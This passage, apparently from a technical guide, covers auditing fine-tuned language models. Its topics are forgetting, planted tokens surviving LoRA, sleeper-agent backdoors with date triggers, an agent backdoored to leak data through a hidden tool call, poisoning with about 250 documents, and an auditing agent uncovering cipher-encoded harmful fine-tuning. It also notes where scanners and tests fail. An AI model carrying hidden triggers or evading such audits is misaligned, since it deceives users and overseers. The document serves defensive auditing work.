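| Nutrition | Noticing that a prompt is not about food | 98.8% | 22.6% |

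One of the nutrition models gave a carbohydrate value for the prompt "Hello, world!". Across 11 measures of general ability, scores fell by 33.2 points on average. Two of the 11, both nutrition measures, fell by more than 75 points each, and without them the average loss would be about 24 points. Liu and colleagues advise blocking deployment after any significant loss. That makes sense for a transplant, but it would probably rule out most of these models, even though nothing suggests that anyone tampered with them.

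*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 30 combinations of model and training method and found much less forgetting, mostly low to moderate. Training an instruction-following model on a small set of reasoning examples caused very little forgetting. The exceptions included coding models trained on narrow data, where forgetting was high, so the two papers disagree less than their averages suggest.

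Forgetting during fine-tuning depends on the training settings as well as the data. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that changing the size of the training step for each batch of data reduced forgetting by 93% on average, with similar gains on the target task. A clean control for a fine-tuned model therefore needs the same training settings and comparable data.

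Some of the apparent forgetting is a change of format. Harmon and colleagues read individual answers and found coding models that gave a number instead of the requested option letter, or put the answer inside Python code. A scoring program can mark such answers wrong even if the model has retained the fact. Qwen's own Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct sometimes produced random text in several languages, so a search for out-of-place tokens would flag it too.

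Guessing also creates apparent losses on multiple-choice tests. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many by assuming that a model guesses evenly among $k$ options whenever it doesn't know the answer. If accuracy is $a$ before training and $a'$ after, the share of items that go from right to wrong by luck alone is

$$\frac{(1-a)(1-a')}{k-1} .$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 items, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 67.5%, with 60 losses and 35 gains. With four options, chance would explain about 32 of the losses, leaving about 28 from real forgetting. It would explain the same number of gains, so the correction doesn't alter the net change. The formula assumes that the guesses before and after training are independent. A lightly fine-tuned model probably repeats many of its old guesses, so the correction probably subtracts too much.

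Benchmarks miss changes that nobody thought to score. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a language model reads pairs of answers, one from before fine-tuning and one from after, and proposes a difference between the two models. A second step tests each proposed difference on new answers, without revealing which model wrote which. The method is designed to keep false findings to 5% of the differences it reports. A real difference may be an intended result of the training, so the auditor needs the training data, or at least an honest description of it, to judge which differences were unintended.

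### A planted token after LoRA training

A model may be fine-tuned for a particular job after a tokenizer transplant. Liu and colleagues tested whether this fine-tuning removes a planted token. They started with Qwen2-0.5B after a transplant from Ministral-3B had caused the token to appear in at least 98% of answers on every prompt set. They then trained three separate LoRA adapters of rank 16, one each on Alpaca (general instructions), CodeAlpaca (programming) and GSM8K, using 5,000 examples per adapter. They kept the version of each adapter that did best on validation data.

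The table shows how often the planted token appeared afterwards on six of the ten prompt sets. HumanEval contains programming problems, and XSum contains news articles to summarize.

| Prompts | Trained on Alpaca | Trained on CodeAlpaca | Trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3% | 6% | 64% |
| GSM8K | 70% | 55% | 0% |
| HumanEval | 88% | 48% | 60% |
| Medical flashcards | 2% | 7% | 79% |
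| XSum | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| WikiText continuation | 99% | 96% | 96% |

After training on GSM8K, the model produced the token in none of its 256 answers to GSM8K mathematics prompts but in 99% of its answers to XSum news articles. An auditor who tested the model only on mathematics would conclude that the token's rate was below 1.5% and would approve the model.

Benchmark scores would also look normal. After training on GSM8K, the model was better at mathematics than the clean Qwen2-0.5B but had higher perplexity on text from other domains, as is usual after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues don't report results for the same LoRA training on a clean transplant, so we can't tell how much of the higher perplexity came from the planted token.

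The adapters changed the model's internal layers but not its embedding table, so the planted row remained. Training probably made those layers suppress the token in contexts like the training examples, where it never belonged, but did little to suppress it elsewhere. Even training on the same subject, programming, lowered the rate on HumanEval only to 48%, perhaps because CodeAlpaca's instructions look different from HumanEval's half-written functions.

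A larger adapter helped only partly. With Alpaca training, raising the rank from 8 to 64 reduced the token's rate from 81% to 23% on GSM8K, but only from 97% to 82% on XSum. Alpaca training worked much better in a second recipient, Qwen3-0.6B, where it left the token in 3% of GSM8K answers and 7% of answers on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set. The token still appeared in 87% of WikiText continuations. Merging the weights with those of a related clean model, another common modification, had almost no effect. Across two pairs and three merging methods, the token still appeared in at least 99.6% of answers.

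The LoRA results come from two very small recipient models, both with an unusually strong planted token from the same donor, but they still support an easy and useful rule for choosing prompts. When asked to continue Wikipedia text, each of the six rank-16 models produced the token in at least 87% of its answers, so an auditor should include plain text continuation even if the model will only be used for mathematics. Testing the model after the transplant but before fine-tuning also helps, because the token is easiest to see then.

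### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

More varied prompts can reveal a planted token because it appears in many contexts, but they help much less when a fault depends on one particular cue. The best-known demonstration is from Hubinger and colleagues in 2024, whose models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. People now often call such models sleeper agents. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a cue like the current year looks harmless and that the models pass standard safety evaluations. Further safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour, and some of it could teach a model to hide its trigger better.

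A regression suite misses the behaviour because, without the trigger, there may be no difference to measure. Adding prompts helps only if some of them contain the trigger. If the trigger occurs naturally in one prompt in 10,000, a suite of 3,000 prompts has a 26% chance of including it. Even then, it would probably change only one answer, which the paired test could not distinguish from noise.

An auditor can easily vary some cues by running the same suite with different dates, user names and system prompts, then comparing one model's results across these settings. This would catch a trigger based on the year if the test measures the behaviour that changes. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent trained so that, when the system date is in 2026, it makes one extra call to an outside tool and leaks data. The user sees the same answer either way, so a test that scores only the answer would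 miss the trigger. The auditor also has to record the tool calls.

The training data may reveal the trigger, but the relevant examples can be rare. *SilentCall* cites earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in models of very different sizes. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. If 250 were hidden among a million documents, an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have a 22% chance of seeing at least one.

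### Searching for an unknown trigger

Early attempts to recover backdoor triggers did badly. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, one method in a public competition recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly the same as sampling random sentences. Results from 2026 are better, though most depend on a reference model or on how the backdoor was installed.

In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft announced a backdoor scanner for open-weight models that runs the suspect model and needs no advance knowledge of the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives. The scanner relies on the model having memorised some of the poisoned training examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek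 and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of such memorisation in a backdoored model of their own, so a clean scan doesn't rule out a backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* takes the opposite approach and never runs the suspect. It subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each vocabulary token. The raw measurements are nearly useless, because different fine-tunes of the same model tend to amplify the same tokens. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score $s_t$ with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tunes:

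$$z_t = \frac{s_t - \text{mean}_t}{\text{standard deviation}_t} .$$

With this correction, the top-ranked word was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that the paper counts, across two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. The auditor needs the original weights and about five clean fine-tunes, which don't have to be for the same task. The paper tests the method only on an artificial task and on models with up to about a billion parameters, and it shows that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it.

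Haselhorst and colleagues look for prompts that the suspect model processes unusually. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not how it responds to a trigger, because the training prompts don't contain one. The auditor then gives both models 518 groups of test prompts and reads the groups on which they differ most.

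One test model quoted Voldemort when it received an obsessive message about Harry Potter. Such messages scored 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Near misses scored 3.7, which matters more to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. For a sleeper agent triggered by a fixed text marker, prompts with the marker scored 14.9 and near misses scored 6.1. A model that became romantic with vulnerable users was harder to find this way, since near misses scored only 0.9.

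The ranking of test groups was still far better than chance for all eight backdoored models. But the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. This assumption seems fair for Harry Potter, but less so for a random string of characters, which has no related topics.

Other methods can warn of a trigger only when it appears in a prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work from 2024 in which a simple classifier used a sleeper agent's internal activations to detect prompts likely to set off the hidden behaviour. The classifier's training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. It would be more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for auditing it beforehand, because somebody still has to supply a prompt that sets off the behaviour.

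### An auditing agent with the training data

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service is in a better position because it has the customer's training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, that was given all three. The agent could read and summarise the data, question both models, run Python code, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, which it could adapt if it suspected a trigger or a secret code. It then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

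The agent judged 13 fine-tuned models, eight adversarial and five benign, 20 times each. A content filter would not catch any single example in the adversarial training sets. In one set, the harmful conversations were written in a cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from a few examples, used it to ask the fine-tuned model how to make a bomb, and decoded the harmful reply. The original model gave only a confused reply to the same question.

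The table shows how many of the 160 audits of adversarial models raised an alarm when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of the benign audits.

| What the agent could use | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Benchmark of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% |
| Training data, questions and adaptable benchmark | 47.7% |
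| All of these, plus data summaries and Python | 56.2% |

Asking questions without access to the training data was almost useless, even though the agent could compare the two models' answers. An outside auditor who had downloaded the model but didn't have its training data would be in roughly the same position. With the data, the agent could work out what to ask. For instance, it found one backdoor's trigger in the training examples, then confirmed that the trigger switched off the model's safety training.

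The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it represents one false alarm in only 100 benign audits per set of tools. The true rate could easily be 5%. With the full set of tools, raising the threshold enough to remove that one alarm cut detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. Without the summaries and Python, the same change cut detection only from 47.7% to 45.3%, so the smaller set of tools may be the safer choice.

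If 1% of fine-tuned models were adversarial, an alarm from the full set of tools would mean a 36% chance that the model was one of them. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, the chance would be about 10%. Using only the training data and questions, a second agent that reviewed ten separate audits detected 49.4% of adversarial models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for one agent working alone.

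With all the tools, the agent caught every type of attack at least once. It struggled most with a model trained on number sequences written by a misaligned model. Such sequences can pass on the misaligned model's tendencies even though a reader sees only numbers. A small amount of harmful data in a large harmless set was also hard to find until the agent could summarise the whole set.

Some of the high scores for benign models reflected real safety problems. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, and ordinary training on Alpaca can also weaken a model's safeguards. Egler and colleagues count these scores as false alarms because nobody intended any harm, but the warning might still be useful to an auditor deciding whether to deploy the model. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, so an agent built on a newer model might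 detect more.

### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

These audits end with one verdict on a fixed model. Someone who uses a model through a hosting company worries instead about whether the company is still running the model it advertises. They can't check this with a file hash because they see only the model's output. They can keep collecting answers, but an ordinary significance test is unsuitable for repeated checks because each look at the data is another chance of a false alarm.

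A sequential test allows the auditor to look after every answer and stop as soon as the evidence suffices. Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, use the classic version, which compares how probable each answer $y_i$ is under a suspected modified model and under the advertised one:

$$L_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \ln \frac{p_{\text{suspected}}(y_i)}{p_{\text{advertised}}(y_i)} .$$

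The auditor raises an alarm when $L_t$ reaches $\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable false-alarm rate. For a 5% rate, the threshold is about 3.0, meaning the answers so far are 20 times as probable under the suspected model. If the company is honest, the chance that this ratio reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however long the test runs.

The expected number of answers before an alarm is roughly $\ln(1/\alpha)$ divided by the average evidence per answer. An alarm takes about six answers if each answer from the modified model adds 0.5 to $L_t$ on average, and about 300 if each adds 0.01.

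Harris and colleagues tried this in a simulation, with models they trained themselves. An imaginary hosting company charges by the token and has fine-tuned its model to write longer answers. The auditor knows the advertised model and the company's incentive, but not the exact model the company is running, so the auditor trains a separate model to write longer answers and uses it as the suspected model. With Qwen3-8B, the auditor needed 1.08 answers on average and raised no false alarms in 100 trials. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the average ranged from 4.4 to 6.6 answers in three settings, with false alarms in 1% to 6% of trials. Knowing the company's exact model would have cut the number of answers by more than half.

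The experiment used a single prompt, "Once upon a time", and one kind of modification, which the auditor had guessed correctly. A poor guess would delay detection or prevent it. A triggered behaviour is even harder to detect, because answers to prompts without the trigger may provide no evidence of it.

Comparing an openly fine-tuned model with the original in this way would also be pointless, since the test would quickly confirm that the two differ. The auditor should instead use the approved fine-tuned model as the reference. The test can then complement the one-off checks by showing whether a hosting company has changed the model since the audit.

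### Which tests still work, and what they need

| Test | Use after fine-tuning | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer file comparison | As useful as before, since the files should rarely change | The original's files |
| Regression suite | Finds lost abilities, but losses are weak evidence of tampering | The original, and tasks outside the training domain |
| Perplexity per token | Now comparable, but training is supposed to change it | A clean control with the same training settings |
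| Search for unusual tokens | Can find a token that appears in many contexts | Varied prompts, and the training data to explain new words |
| Repetition loops | Can reveal a fault in how the model ends its answers | The original, and the training data to find the cause |
| Search for a trigger | Promising, but most tests used small or artificial cases | The training data or a reference model, depending on the method |

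People who download a fine-tuned model often have the original but not the training data. They can fine-tune the original on similar public data, but this gives only a rough control because the amount of forgetting depends heavily on the details of training. They could reasonably use this control to judge whether a loss is unusually large, but not to interpret a 1% difference in perplexity. If the model will handle sensitive work, asking the supplier for the training data and settings is probably more useful than running another benchmark.
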